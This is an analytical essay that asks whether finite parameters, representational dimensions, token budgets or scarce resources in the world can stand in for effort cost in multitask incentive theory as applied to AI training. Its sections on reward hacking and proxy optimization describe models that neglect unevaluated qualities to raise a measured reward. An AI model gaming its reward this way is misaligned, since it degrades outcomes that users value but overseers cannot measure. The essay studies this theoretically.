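# Finite model capacity and interference between tasks as a substitute for effort cost

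## Effort cost in the economics of multitask work

In the economics of incentives, a multitask problem arises when a worker has several duties and the employer can measure only some of them. Pay that depends on the measured duties draws effort towards them and away from the rest. A school that pays teachers by their pupils' test scores may get higher scores but duller lessons. A factory that pays by the piece may get more pieces, but of lower quality and from neglected machines. In the standard theory, this loss on the unmeasured duties, called the distortion, arises because effort is costly to the worker and effort on one duty makes effort on another more costly.

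Developers of AI models also reward what they can measure, even when they care about more than that. A company may reward a model for writing programs that pass a set of tests, but also want humans to be able to read those programs. Some proposals, such as *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026), apply the economists' result directly to AI. But a trained model has no effort cost, which is what links tasks in the standard theory. If rewarding one task still damages another, something else must link them. Two candidates are finite capacity (a network can store and represent only so much) and interference (learning one task disturbs what the same network does on another). Whether either can replace effort cost depends on what effort cost does in the economists' model.

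### The 1991 model

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, wanted to explain why many jobs pay a fixed wage when earlier theory predicted that employers would tie pay to results wherever they could measure them. Their leading example is a teacher who can spend effort t₁ on basic skills, which a standardized test measures, and effort t₂ on higher-order thinking, which no test measures.

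The teacher bears a personal cost C(t₁, t₂), the money value to her of what she gives up by working. The school gets a benefit B(t₁, t₂). It sees only a noisy test result, x = t₁ + ε, where ε is a random error with mean zero and variance σ². It pays a wage αx + β, in which α is the piece rate and β a fixed salary. The teacher dislikes risk to a degree r, so a wage that swings with the noise is worth ½rα²σ² less to her than its average. Adding up what both sides get gives the joint surplus:

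B(t₁, t₂) − C(t₁, t₂) − ½rα²σ²

The salary β drops out of this sum because it only moves money from one side to the other. The best piece rate α maximizes the sum, given how the teacher responds to it.

Her response comes from maximizing αt₁ − C(t₁, t₂). Write C₁ and C₂ for the marginal costs of the two tasks (the cost of a little more effort on each), and C₁₁, C₂₂ and C₁₂ for the rates at which those marginal costs change. She raises t₁ until C₁ = α. Thinking skills earn her nothing extra, so she stops at C₂ = 0, the point where more of that work would begin to be a burden. If the school now raises α a little, C₂ has to stay at zero while t₁ goes up, and this fixes what happens to the other task:

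change in t₂ = −(C₁₂/C₂₂) × change in t₁

The same two conditions give the strength of her response on the measured task: t₁ rises by 1/(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂) for each unit of α. Putting both responses into the joint surplus and setting its slope in α to zero yields Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula:

α = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + r·σ²·(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

Here B₁ and B₂ are the values to the school of a little more effort on each task. The numerator is the net value of one more unit of measured effort, which is its direct value B₁ minus the value of the thinking skills the teacher gives up to supply it. The denominator is the discount for risk. It grows with her risk aversion and the noise in the test, and it is larger when her effort responds less to pay.

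The piece rate affects the unmeasured task only through C₁₂. If C₁₂ is positive, an hour of drilling makes an hour of discussion more tiring, the two tasks are substitutes in the teacher's cost, and a higher piece rate lowers t₂. If C₁₂ is negative, the tasks are complements, and the school should pay more for test scores than it otherwise would, because doing so also improves thinking skills. If C₁₂ is zero, the formula reduces to B₁/(1 + rσ²C₁₁), and the school can set the piece rate as though the second task did not exist. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that the cross term of the employer's benefit function does not appear in the formula. The interaction that matters is the one in the teacher's private cost, however much the two kinds of teaching reinforce each other in the pupils.

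Better tests of basic skills would not remove the problem either. Even with a perfect test (σ² = 0), the denominator is 1 and the numerator does not change. The piece rate is negative if B₁ is smaller than B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂, even for a task the school values.

### A worked example

Take a cost function in which the teacher would happily do two units of each task on a flat salary:

C = ½(t₁ − 2)² + ½(t₂ − 2)² + c(t₁ − 2)(t₂ − 2)

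The number c is the cross term C₁₂, and both C₁₁ and C₂₂ equal 1. If the school pays 0.9 per unit of t₁, the teacher's two conditions become (t₁ − 2) + c(t₂ − 2) = 0.9 and (t₂ − 2) + c(t₁ − 2) = 0. With c = 0.5, t₁ = 3.2 and t₂ = 1.4, so she has cut the unmeasured task by almost a third from 2. With c = 0, t₁ = 2.9 and t₂ = 2, so the piece rate still gets her to do more of the measured task but doesn't change how much she does of the unmeasured one.

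To see how this affects the best piece rate, suppose the school values both tasks equally, so B = t₁ + t₂, and let rσ² = 1/9, which makes 0.9 the best rate when c = 0.

| c | t₁ at a rate of 0.9 | t₂ at a rate of 0.9 | Gain in joint surplus over a flat wage | Best piece rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 1.215 | 1.38 |
| 0 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 1.4 | 0.015 | 0.46 |
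| 0.8 | 4.5 | 0 | −0.67 | 0.19 |

At c = 0.5 the incentive is nearly worthless, because the extra test results barely outweigh the lost discussion and the teacher's extra effort. At c = 0.8 she abandons the second task, and the two sides' combined payoff would be higher with a flat wage.

The two units of unpaid effort matter because without them there would be no thinking skills to lose. Older models of incentives ruled out such effort by assuming that a worker does nothing without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume instead that people enjoy work up to a limit. One of their results combines this with an extreme form of substitution, in which cost depends only on total attention, t₁ + t₂. A homeowner hires a builder whose punctuality can be measured but whose care cannot. On a flat fee, the builder works up to the limit of what he enjoys and is indifferent about how to divide his time,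 so he is willing to divide it as the homeowner wants. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, makes him put all his attention into punctuality, and a job done without care is worth nothing. The best contract is therefore a fixed fee, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

Employers have alternatives to flat pay. When tasks are substitutes, an employer can encourage one by rewarding it or by weakening the rewards for competing tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend giving measurable tasks to one person with strong incentives and unmeasurable tasks to another with weak incentives. The link between the tasks' effort costs then does no harm, because no one performs both.

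### Measures that point away from the goal

Incentive pay can misdirect effort even without cost substitution. In George Baker's 1992 article on incentive contracts and performance measurement, the worker sees what each situation calls for, but the employer sees only a proxy that does not distinguish between situations. The worker therefore puts effort where it raises the proxy rather than where it does the most good. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that this model fits their own framework if effort in each situation is treated as a separate task and total cost is the average of the costs in the separate situations. That cost function has no cross terms, so the worker misallocates effort even though effort in one situation does not make effort in another any harder.

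Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, gives a version simple enough to solve in a few lines; Gibbons and Kaplan (2015), in *Formal Measures in Informal Management*, credit the basic model to Feltham and Xie in 1994. The worker takes two actions, a₁ and a₂. Their true value to the employer is y = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ plus noise. The measure is p = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂ plus noise, and pay is a salary plus b times p. The cost of effort is ½a₁² + ½a₂², and Gibbons notes outright that this choice rules out actions that compete for the worker's attention. A worker indifferent to risk then sets a₁ = g₁b and a₂ = g₂b. The joint surplus is b(f₁g₁ + f₂g₂) − ½b²(g₁² + g₂²), which is largest at

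b* = (f₁g₁ + f₂g₂)/(g₁² + g₂²) = (‖f‖/‖g‖) × the cosine of the angle between f and g

The ratio of lengths ‖f‖/‖g‖ only corrects for units. The cosine shows how closely the performance measure aligns with the goal. It is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when effort to raise the measure does nothing for the goal. At the best bonus rate, the surplus is ½‖f‖² times the squared cosine, so the squared cosine is the share of the attainable gain that a misaligned measure can deliver. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes performance measures by two numbers, distortion and risk. Distortion there is a fault of the measure, whereas the teacher's distortion is a loss on a task.

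Gibbons cites the case of Sears, which until 1992 paid the mechanics in its car-repair shops according to the profits on repairs that customers authorized. Mechanics talked customers into unnecessary repairs. We can explain this without assuming that selling those repairs left the mechanics too tired to do honest ones.

The usefulness of a performance measure depends on which actions a bonus tied to it encourages, so a high correlation between the measure and the goal offers little assurance. A division's accounting earnings and the firm's share price may move together simply because the business cycle drives both, while a bonus on earnings encourages managers to neglect the long run.

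The two mechanisms can produce the same pattern of effort. Suppose the goal weighs speed and care equally, f = (1, 1), and the measure counts finished pieces, which speed raises and care lowers, g = (1, −0.5). Here a₁ and a₂ are departures from what the worker does unpaid. A bonus of 0.9 raises speed by 0.9 and lowers care by 0.45. The teacher with c = 0.5 raised one task by 1.2 and lowered the other by 0.6. In both cases the neglected task falls by half of what the rewarded one gains, so someone who saw only the efforts could not tell which mechanism was at work.

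The two distortions have different remedies. If a better timetable or a lighter load meant that drilling no longer tired the teacher for discussion, her c would fall to zero and her distortion would vanish. The same change would not reduce the piece worker's distortion, because his cost function has no link between the tasks. He needs a different measure. In Gibbons and Kaplan's model, the employer pays a fixed sum to replace p with a measure at a smaller angle to the goal. Until then, the employer should keep the bonus low. The best rate in this example is 0.4, and at 0.9 the two parties together are worse off than with no bonus.

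### Three roles of effort cost

The teacher's cost function therefore does several jobs at once, and it is easy to credit one of them with the work of another.

Effort cost limits how much the worker does. Her marginal cost rises as she works more, at rates set by C₁₁ and C₂₂. In the c = 0 case with C₁₁ = 1, a piece rate of 0.9 produces 0.9 extra units. If C₁₁ were 0.1, the same rate would produce nine units, and if effort had no cost, any positive rate would produce unlimited effort.

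The cost of effort can also make tasks substitutes. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) defines tasks as substitutes when effort on one raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, and as complements when it lowers it. Only the cross-partial C₁₂ has this role. The teacher with c = 0 has an ordinary cost of effort and tires as she works more, but her pay does not reduce her effort on any task.

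Effort cost also sets the worker against the employer, because she bears C while the school enjoys B. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay for Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) lists two difficulties in such relationships: the parties' preferences are not aligned, and the employer measures performance imperfectly. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) defines moral hazard by two similar conditions, that an action is costly to whoever takes it and that others observe it imperfectly. Without the cost, much of the conflict disappears. A worker with no stake in how she spends her time is willing to do what the employer asks, as the builder on a flat fee was.

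Tasks can substitute for one another without a conflict of interest. A volunteer teacher who never tires and wants only what the school wants still has a fixed number of hours, so time spent on spelling is time not spent on discussion. She will divide the day sensibly if the school asks for good teaching, but if it asks for the highest possible test scores and she takes the request literally, she will drop the discussions, even though she resents nothing and saves herself no trouble.

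### Training an AI model

An AI model is more like the volunteer than the salaried teacher, but how close the likeness is depends on what training does. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A large language model has billions of them or more. The model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text. It writes by drawing fragments one after another from these probabilities.

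Training needs a loss, a single number that is high when the network does badly. For a language model the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the fragment that actually came next, averaged over many examples. The gradient of the loss is the list of rates at which the loss would change with each parameter. A gradient step moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

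θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient, and η for a small number that sets the step size. Training repeats this step an enormous number of times.

Developers usually train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a large and varied collection, and in doing so gains some ability at tasks such as translation, calculation and programming. Fine-tuning trains the same parameters further on something narrower, such as examples of helpful answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and a person, a program or another model gives each one a score, called the reward. Gradient steps then shift probability from low-scoring answers to high-scoring ones.

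In the parallel with the teacher, reward on a measurable quality takes the place of the piece rate. The many abilities left over from pretraining, most of which later rewards don't measure, take the place of her two units of unpaid effort and could be lost in training. But the reward is a number that sets the direction and size of the changes to the parameters, not income that the model weighs against leisure. The developer pays for the electricity and computing time used in training. The training objective includes the reward but no effort-cost term C unless the developer adds one.

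A trained model does not tire, so it has no effort cost C and therefore no C₁₂ to link its tasks. A reward can still point away from the goal, as Baker's measures do, because that mechanism doesn't need a cost link between tasks. But for an unmeasured ability that the reward neither raises nor lowers directly, the economic model predicts the same result as for the teacher with c = 0, which is more of the measured task and no less of the other. If a trained model's tasks are substitutes, something other than effort cost must make them so.

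## Limits in a trained model that could take the place of effort cost

A limit can take the place of effort cost only if it makes the unrewarded task worse when the rewarded one improves, as C₁₂ did for the teacher. The loss must also come from a shortage in the model, not from a reward that itself favors doing the unrewarded task worse. One check is to imagine giving the model more of the supposedly scarce resource. If it could then make the same gain on the rewarded task without getting worse at the other, the shortage explains the loss. The piece worker would fail this check, because care lowers his count of finished pieces however many hours he has.

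The simplest shortage is a fixed budget B of some resource, divided between two tasks so that e₁ + e₂ ≤ B. The teacher cut her unmeasured work by C₁₂/C₂₂ for each unit she added to the measured work. Once the model has used its whole budget, the same ratio is fixed at 1, because each extra unit for task 1 is taken from task 2. The shadow price of the budget, which is the improvement that one more unit would bring, corresponds to the teacher's marginal cost. If the model has units to spare, the shadow price is zero and it can do more of task 1 without doing less of task 2. Every network has a finite number of parameters, but this matters here only if the tasks compete for them.

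### Five candidates

At least five limits could take the place of effort cost. They differ in whether they apply during training or use, and in whether a larger model relaxes them.

| Limit | When it applies | Does a larger model relax it? | Does it pass the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Training | Yes | Yes, if tasks compete for storage |
| Representational dimensions | Training and use | Yes, if the model is wider | Yes, if the tasks' features don't fit without overlap |
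| Distance moved from the starting model | Training | No, the developer sets it | Usually not |
| Computation per answer | Use | Not by itself | Yes, if the tasks need separate work |
| Resources in the world | Use | No | No, because the limit lies outside the model |

The number of parameters is the most literal limit on a model's capacity. A network with N parameters of b bits each can hold at most N × b bits of information about its training data, so facts and skills may have to compete for space. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025, *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*) trained language models of different sizes on web text mixed with invented biographies. A model with 410 million parameters learned almost none of the biographies when they made up 30% of the data or less, but got about 80% of the facts right when they made up 40%.

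Too few repetitions did not explain the poor recall when biographies made up a small share of the mixture. Gu and colleagues trained a model with 70 million parameters on a mixture with 20% biographies until it had seen each one about 3,000 times, and it still recalled almost nothing. As model size increased, accuracy for a given mixture stayed near zero up to a certain size and then climbed quickly above 60%.

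Their explanation is that a network with limited capacity uses it for whatever lowers its average loss most per unit of capacity. Most of the data is web text, so a small model uses its capacity there. Biographies become worth storing only when the model is large enough that using more capacity on web text would lower the loss very little. This passes the test, since a larger model can learn both. But the small models never learned the biographies, so the experiment shows one kind of data preventing another from being learned, which is not quite the same as a reward erasing an ability the model already had.

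The number of representational dimensions is another limit. Each layer of a network passes on a list of numbers of fixed length, and that length is the number of dimensions. Each feature that later layers use (that a word is a verb, say, or that a sentence is about money) is represented by a direction in this space. The developer chooses the number of dimensions, and training determines which direction represents each feature. These directions then stay the same whenever the model runs. Features can overlap, but strengthening those for one task may then make those for another harder to distinguish. Making a model wider increases the number of dimensions in each layer, while adding layers leaves that number unchanged.

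Developers also restrict how far reinforcement learning moves a model from its starting point, often through a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far its output probabilities have shifted. Two rewarded tasks may compete for the limited change this allows. But the model already has the unrewarded abilities left over from pretraining, so keeping it close to its starting point tends to protect them. This limit therefore usually works in the opposite direction from an effort cost.

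Computation per answer applies when someone uses the model. A model that must finish within a fixed number of tokens (the fragments of text it reads and writes) can spend them on checking its facts or on explaining its answer, and what goes to one is not available for the other. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, treat tokens as effort. In their model, a provider spends x tokens on an answer and receives a share α of its value. Quality is M(1 − e^(−kx)), where M is the best that the AI model can do and k sets how quickly it gets there. If each token costs c, the provider stops at

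x = (1/k) · ln(αMk/c)

The number of tokens rises with the share and falls with the price. This reintroduces an effort cost, but the provider bears it by paying for the computation, and the network bears none. This model also has only one quality, so crowding out occurs only if the number of tokens is fixed and someone asks for two things at once.

A larger AI model doesn't necessarily relax this limit. In Sreenivas and Larson's set-up, the more capable model has a higher ceiling M but also a higher price per token, so the same money buys fewer tokens. More computation doesn't always raise quality in real agents either, which *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) lists among its limitations.

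### Scarcity in the world

The remaining candidate is scarcity outside the model. A system that recommends videos has one screen to fill and a few minutes of each user's attention, and a larger network doesn't increase either. AI researchers have studied this kind of scarcity for longer than the others, although they began by simply borrowing the economists' conclusion.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a reward function to an employment contract that leaves things out. A designer may think of fetching coffee as one task when it is two, fetching the coffee and not harming the people in the break room. Driving is harder because a designer can reward a car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but would struggle to reward it for accommodating other drivers so that traffic flows. Following Holmstrom and Milgrom, they suggest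 weakening the reward for speed, and sometimes leaving an easily measured outcome out of the reward.

They note that an AI system, unlike an employee, gets its goal from the designer, but their discussion of multitasking does not identify what replaces the teacher's effort cost. Their advice depends on this, because a school has no reason to weaken the piece rate if effort on one task does not change the teacher's marginal cost of effort on the other (C₁₂ = 0). In both of their examples, the link between tasks seems to come from the environment. However many parameters the system has, the quickest way to the coffee may run through people, and two cars cannot occupy the same gap in traffic.

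Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, put the scarcity in the world explicitly. They describe the state of the world by a list of L attributes, s = (s₁, …, s_L), all of which the human values. The human's utility U(s) rises with each attribute. A state is possible only if

C(s) ≤ 0

Here C stands for a limit on physical resources, such as space or attention, and no longer for effort cost. C increases when any attribute increases, so once resources run out, increasing one attribute requires decreasing another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The AI system maximizes a proxy utility that depends on only J of the L attributes, with J < L.

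Their first theorem is that if optimization settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its floor. If a missing attribute were still above its floor, optimization would not have finished, because the system could increase its score by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy.

A state with some attributes at their floors need not be a disaster, so the main theorem gives two conditions under which optimization does serious harm. First, the possible states worth at least any given amount must form a compact set. Here that means roughly that nobody can keep changing the world in one direction without reaching a state that is either impossible or bad. Second, at least one missing attribute must have a low enough floor. Under these conditions, optimizing any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually pushes the human's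 utility below any given level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that without compactness there is no such guarantee.

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives a simple case without compactness. Suppose x + y ≤ 5, the human's utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. Each unit of x that the system gives up allows one more unit of y, which the human values twice as much, so the system can neglect x completely and the human still gains. Harm requires trades that get worse as the system makes more of them. This happens when each further gain in the rewarded attribute matters less to the human or uses more resources.

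Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their theorem with a recommendation system that affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers reward only the first two. For example, if revenue and engagement start at 3 each and diversity and well-being at 6 each, total utility is 18 and the squares add up to 90, which leaves some slack. The system can raise the first two attributes to about 3.7 without lowering the other two, which brings utility to 19.5. After that, it can raise them further only by lowering the other two. Utility still rises a little, to 20 when all four attributes are at 5, and then falls. If the floors are at zero, the system ends with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero, for a total of 14.1.

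The slack disappears early in this example, and improving the recommender does not bring it back, since a better optimizer only reaches the final state sooner. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider other remedies. If the system could hold the missing attributes constant, the human could give it a proxy that only increased when true utility did. They admit that this is hard when the missing attributes are many and unknown. Humans could also keep revising the proxy as the world changes, but Neth objects that choosing the right revisions requires measuring the things that people used a proxy for because they were hard to measure.

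He also thinks that the theorem has the wrong conditions. They are too weak in one respect, because they don't require the floors to be low. Suppose that possible states satisfy 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, with both attributes at least zero, and that utility is x + y. A system that starts at (2, 2) and maximizes x ends near (4.25, 0), so utility rises from 4 to about 4.25 even though the set is compact. The conditions are also too strong, because they exclude any utility function with a lower bound, and a proxy can surely do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

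Neth instead proposes two balance conditions. Minimal Balance requires that in the best possible states, at least one attribute missing from the proxy is above its floor. Maximizing the proxy then cannot reach the best outcome. Actual Balance, which is stronger, requires that some missing attribute is above its floor today and that every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today. Maximizing the proxy then leaves people worse off than they started. The recommender in the illustration meets Actual Balance because its attributes initially added up to 18, and with well-being at zero the other three can add up to at most 17.3.

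On either account, the unrewarded attributes get worse because the rewarded ones take their resources, however large the network is. This substitutes for the teacher's link between tasks, but it is not a limit on the model.

### A finite budget of inference

Jiacheng Wang and Jinbin Huang move the scarcity inside the AI system in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. They describe the model's output by N separate qualities, such as accuracy, clarity and brevity, of which the evaluation covers only K. The model divides its resources among them subject to what they call Axiom 4:

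e₁ + e₂ + … + e_N ≤ B

Their justification is that inference, the running of a trained model, always uses finite computation. Quality i depends on the resources it receives through a function gᵢ(eᵢ), which always rises but with diminishing returns. The designer values each quality with a weight wᵢ. The model acts as if it had different weights:

- for a quality that the evaluation covers, λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ
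- for a quality that it doesn't cover, (1 − λ)wᵢ

In these formulas, rᵢ is the weight of quality i in the reward. The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the gap in alignment. Near 0, the model has absorbed the designer's goals and acts on them, and near 1 it follows only the evaluation. Wang and Huang need only the model's behaviour to fit the formula, and they do not claim that the model calculates any of this.

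The model does best when one more unit of resources would bring the same weighted improvement in any quality. That common value is the shadow price of the budget. The designer would apply the same rule with the true weights, but in the model's weights each unevaluated quality keeps only a fraction 1 − λ of its true weight, while every evaluated quality keeps a larger fraction. Wang and Huang deduce that unevaluated qualities get less than they would in the designer's best division, provided that both divisions give every quality some resources. The designer's total value is therefore lower than it could have been.

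The budget is the only source of the tradeoff between qualities, as C₁₂ was for the teacher's tasks. Without it, the model could raise every quality at once, since every gᵢ keeps rising. Wang and Huang regard their axioms as undeniable, but their theorem needs more than the claim that computation is finite, which is hard to deny. It also needs the qualities to use up a shared budget separately and the model to always use all of it. Separate use is doubtful for some qualities, since clear variable names in a program take almost no computation away from making the program work.

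Wang and Huang partly concede this when they discuss correlated qualities. Careful reasoning may improve both accuracy and coherence, so resources that the model spends on an evaluated quality can also benefit an unevaluated one. They argue that this weakens the distortion but doesn't remove it as long as the correlation is imperfect. Their argument concerns the best division of the budget. If the tasks overlap enough, an unrewarded quality can get less than its best share and still be better than it was before the reward, in which case the model has not met the first half of the test.

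### What a larger budget changes

The theorem establishes that there is a loss at every budget, but not how large it is. It therefore leaves open whether a more capable model, if it has a larger budget, would have less distortion. This question of scale arises because Wang and Huang later use B to stand for the model's capability as well as its computation, in a part of their argument that they label as conjecture.

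The answer depends on the shape of the functions gᵢ. To illustrate, suppose the designer values two qualities equally, so the true weights are (1, 1). If the evaluation covers only the first, with r₁ = 1 and λ = 0.5, the effective weights are (1, 0.5).

Suppose first that each quality is the square root of the resources it receives. The model maximizes √e₁ + 0.5√e₂, so it chooses e₁ = 4e₂ and gives the unmeasured quality 20% of the budget B, where the designer would have given it 50%. The true value of the result is √(0.8B) + √(0.2B) ≈ 1.342√B, compared with a best possible 1.414√B. The loss is about 5% for any B.

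Now suppose that quality saturates, so that each task's quality is 1 − exp(−e), which can approach 1 but never pass it. Sreenivas and Larson use this curve for tokens, with M and k set to 1. The best split is now e₁ − e₂ = ln 2, or about 0.69. This gap stays the same as the budget grows, but it matters less and less because both qualities approach 1.

| Budget B | Loss with square roots | Share for the unmeasured quality | Loss with saturation | Share for the unmeasured quality |
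|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1% | 20% | 9.4% | 15% |
| 2 | 5.1% | 20% | 3.5% | 33% |
| 5 | 5.1% | 20% | 0.5% | 43% |
| 10 | 5.1% | 20% | 0.04% | 47% |

In this set-up, scale reduces the proportional loss only where qualities saturate. With square roots, the absolute loss grows from 0.10 at a budget of 2 to 0.23 at a budget of 10. The unmeasured quality more than doubles over the same range, so a user comparing the two models would see an improvement on both tasks and might not suspect a problem. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* contains a related result, in which the budget is the computation that a model may use on an answer. A larger budget scales up the outputs that a designer can obtain but does not add to the mixtures of qualities that are possible.

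As the budget grows from 2 to 10, the shadow price (the gain from one more unit) falls from 0.40 to 0.18 with square roots and from 0.26 to 0.005 with saturation. A resource can therefore become much less scarce in this sense while the model still divides it just as badly.

Saturation helps only because the model still gives a little effective weight to the unmeasured quality. If that weight were zero, the model would put its whole budget into the measured quality, since each additional unit would still bring some small gain. The loss with saturating qualities would then be about 32% at a budget of 2 and 50% at a budget of 10. Wang and Huang exclude this case by requiring λ to be less than 1. How much weight a real model keeps on qualities that no reward covers is an open question, and a larger budget cannot increase that weight.

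Sreenivas and Larson note that reasoning models on hard problems often need a burn-in period, a number of tokens they must use before accuracy rises above zero. If two tasks each need such a period and the token budget covers only one, even a perfectly aligned model has to abandon one of the tasks. A budget large enough to cover both periods removes this conflict.

The same arithmetic applies to storage if e₁ and e₂ stand for the parameters that a network devotes to two tasks, and in that case adding parameters does enlarge the budget. Which curve fits better probably varies with the task. Sreenivas and Larson cite several studies in which accuracy levels off as models spend more tokens, but accuracy on a fixed set of questions cannot exceed 100%, so some levelling off is inevitable. Knowledge of rare facts, or the search for faults in a large program, may keep improving for much longer.

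## How a network divides limited dimensions among features and tasks

Several features can use the same representational dimensions, which makes dimensions harder to divide than a fixed budget of tokens or money, where each unit goes to one task or the other. How much one feature loses when another gains depends on how much their directions overlap.

Suppose a layer passes on only two numbers. We can draw them as a point on a plane, with the verb feature along the horizontal direction and the money feature along the vertical one. Later layers can read each feature without error because moving along one direction leaves the other number unchanged. No third direction in the plane is at right angles to both, so the network can either leave out a third feature or spread three directions around the plane so that each overlaps with the others. If the directions overlap, a strong signal for one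 feature looks like a weak signal for the other two.

A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. Because of the overlap, an active feature also produces false signals for other features. Superposition works best when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time. Few sentences are about both money and volcanoes, for example, so the false signals rarely add up, and later layers can filter out the weak ones.

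### The share of a dimension that a feature gets

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat the choice of directions as a problem of dividing a scarce resource. They define the capacity of feature i as

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ · Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Here Wᵢ is the vector (list of numbers) that represents feature i in the layer, and the sum runs over all features, including i. Cᵢ is a capacity, unrelated to the teacher's cost C. The product Wᵢ · Wⱼ is zero when the two vectors are at right angles, so a feature that overlaps with no other feature has a capacity of 1. A feature that the network ignores has a capacity of 0.

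A feature's capacity is the fraction of a dimension that it has to itself. If two features of equal length point in opposite directions along one line, each has a capacity of 1/(1 + 1), or a half. If three features of length 1 point at 120 degrees to one another in a plane, the dot product of any two is −½, its square is ¼, and each feature has a capacity of 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼), or two thirds. The three capacities add up to 2, the number of dimensions. Scherlis and colleagues prove that no arrangement of features can have a total capacity greater than the number of dimensions, D.

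Training therefore has to minimize the loss subject to

C₁ + C₂ + … + C_N ≤ D, with each Cᵢ between 0 and 1

If more capacity always helps, the network uses all D dimensions. The standard way to solve such a problem is to attach a multiplier, λ, to the limit on the total. The multiplier is the shadow price of a dimension. At the best division, every feature is in one of three states:

- The network ignores it, because even the first sliver of capacity would lower the loss by less than the price.
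- It shares dimensions with others, and a little more capacity for it would lower the loss by exactly the price.
- It has a full dimension, and even the last sliver is worth more than the price.

Scherlis and colleagues point out that this rule doesn't depend on their definition of capacity. It requires only that extra capacity never increases the loss and that the network can produce any division within the limits.

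### A formula for the division

To say how much each feature gets, they need a specific task. They choose one in which the correct output is a weighted sum of squares:

y = v₁x₁² + v₂x₂² + … + v_N x_N²

The number xᵢ is the strength of feature i in a given example, and vᵢ is its importance. The network has only D units with which to compute this sum. Each unit squares a mixture of features, and the network adds up the results. Squaring a mixture produces terms that do not belong in the answer, as (x₁ + x₂)² contains 2x₁x₂. These terms are the interference. With nᵢ for the squared length of Wᵢ, the average loss is

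(k − 1) Σᵢ (nᵢ − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ nᵢ² (1/Cᵢ − 1)

The first sum measures how far the network is from giving each feature its proper weight, and the second measures the interference. The number k is the kurtosis of the features, which is high when a feature is usually absent and occasionally strong. A feature present a fraction p of the time, with a strength drawn uniformly from a range centered on zero, has a kurtosis of 9/(5p). When features are rare, unwanted products such as 2x₁x₂ are usually zero, so the first sum counts for more in the loss and the network can tolerate more overlap.

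The best division, for k above 3, is

Cᵢ = ((k − 1)/(k − 3)) · (vᵢ/λ) − 2/(k − 3)

with any value below 0 replaced by 0 and any value above 1 replaced by 1. In this formula λ is the ratio nᵢ/Cᵢ, which is the same for all features that share dimensions. An extra unit of capacity lowers the loss by 2nᵢ²/Cᵢ², so the shadow price is now 2λ². The network ignores a feature whose importance is below 2λ/(k − 1), gives a full dimension to one whose importance is above λ, and gives anything in between a fraction. The value of λ follows from the requirement that the capacities add up to D.

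For example, if the kurtosis is 9, which corresponds to features present 20% of the time, the formula becomes Cᵢ = (4/3)(vᵢ/λ) − 1/3. Suppose there are two dimensions and three features, with importances of 1, 1 and 0.5. The capacities add up to 2 when λ = 10/9, which gives the features capacities of 0.87, 0.87 and 0.27. A reward for a task that relies on the first feature might then raise that feature's importance to 2.

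| Dimensions | Importances | Capacities | Shadow price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1, 1, 0.5 | 0.87, 0.87, 0.27 | 2.47 |
| 2 | 2, 1, 0.5 | 1, 0.78, 0.22 | 2.88 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 0.5 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2, 1, 0.5 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 |

With two dimensions, the first feature gains 0.13 of a dimension and the other two lose 0.09 and 0.04, although their importances have not changed. The second feature's contribution to the loss rises from 0.30 to 0.53, and the third's rises from 0.81 to 0.93. The same thing happened to the teacher's discussions when the school paid for test scores, but the network has no effort cost. With three dimensions, the same change does not affect the other features, just as the teacher's second task was unaffected when C₁₂ was zero. The example therefore passes the test for a shortage in the model.

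The crowding out also has a limit that the teacher's case lacks. The first feature reaches a full dimension when its importance is 1.2. Raising its importance further, even to 200, takes nothing more from the other two features. A higher piece rate, by contrast, keeps drawing the teacher away from discussion until she abandons it. This gives some reason to doubt that a strong reward will take over the whole network, but a task like programming uses many features, and a stronger reward can cause the network to use new ones.

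Whether features share dimensions also depends on their sparsity. If k is 3 or less, there is no benefit to sharing, and the D most important features get one dimension each. For the kind of feature above, k is 3 or less when the feature is present at least 60% of the time. In the example, the third feature would then get no dimension, and doubling the importance of the first would have no effect. But raising the third's importance from 0.5 to just above 1 would give it a full dimension and leave one of the others with none. So a small change in importance can make one common feature replace another entirely, whereas rare features lose capacity gradually as others become more important.

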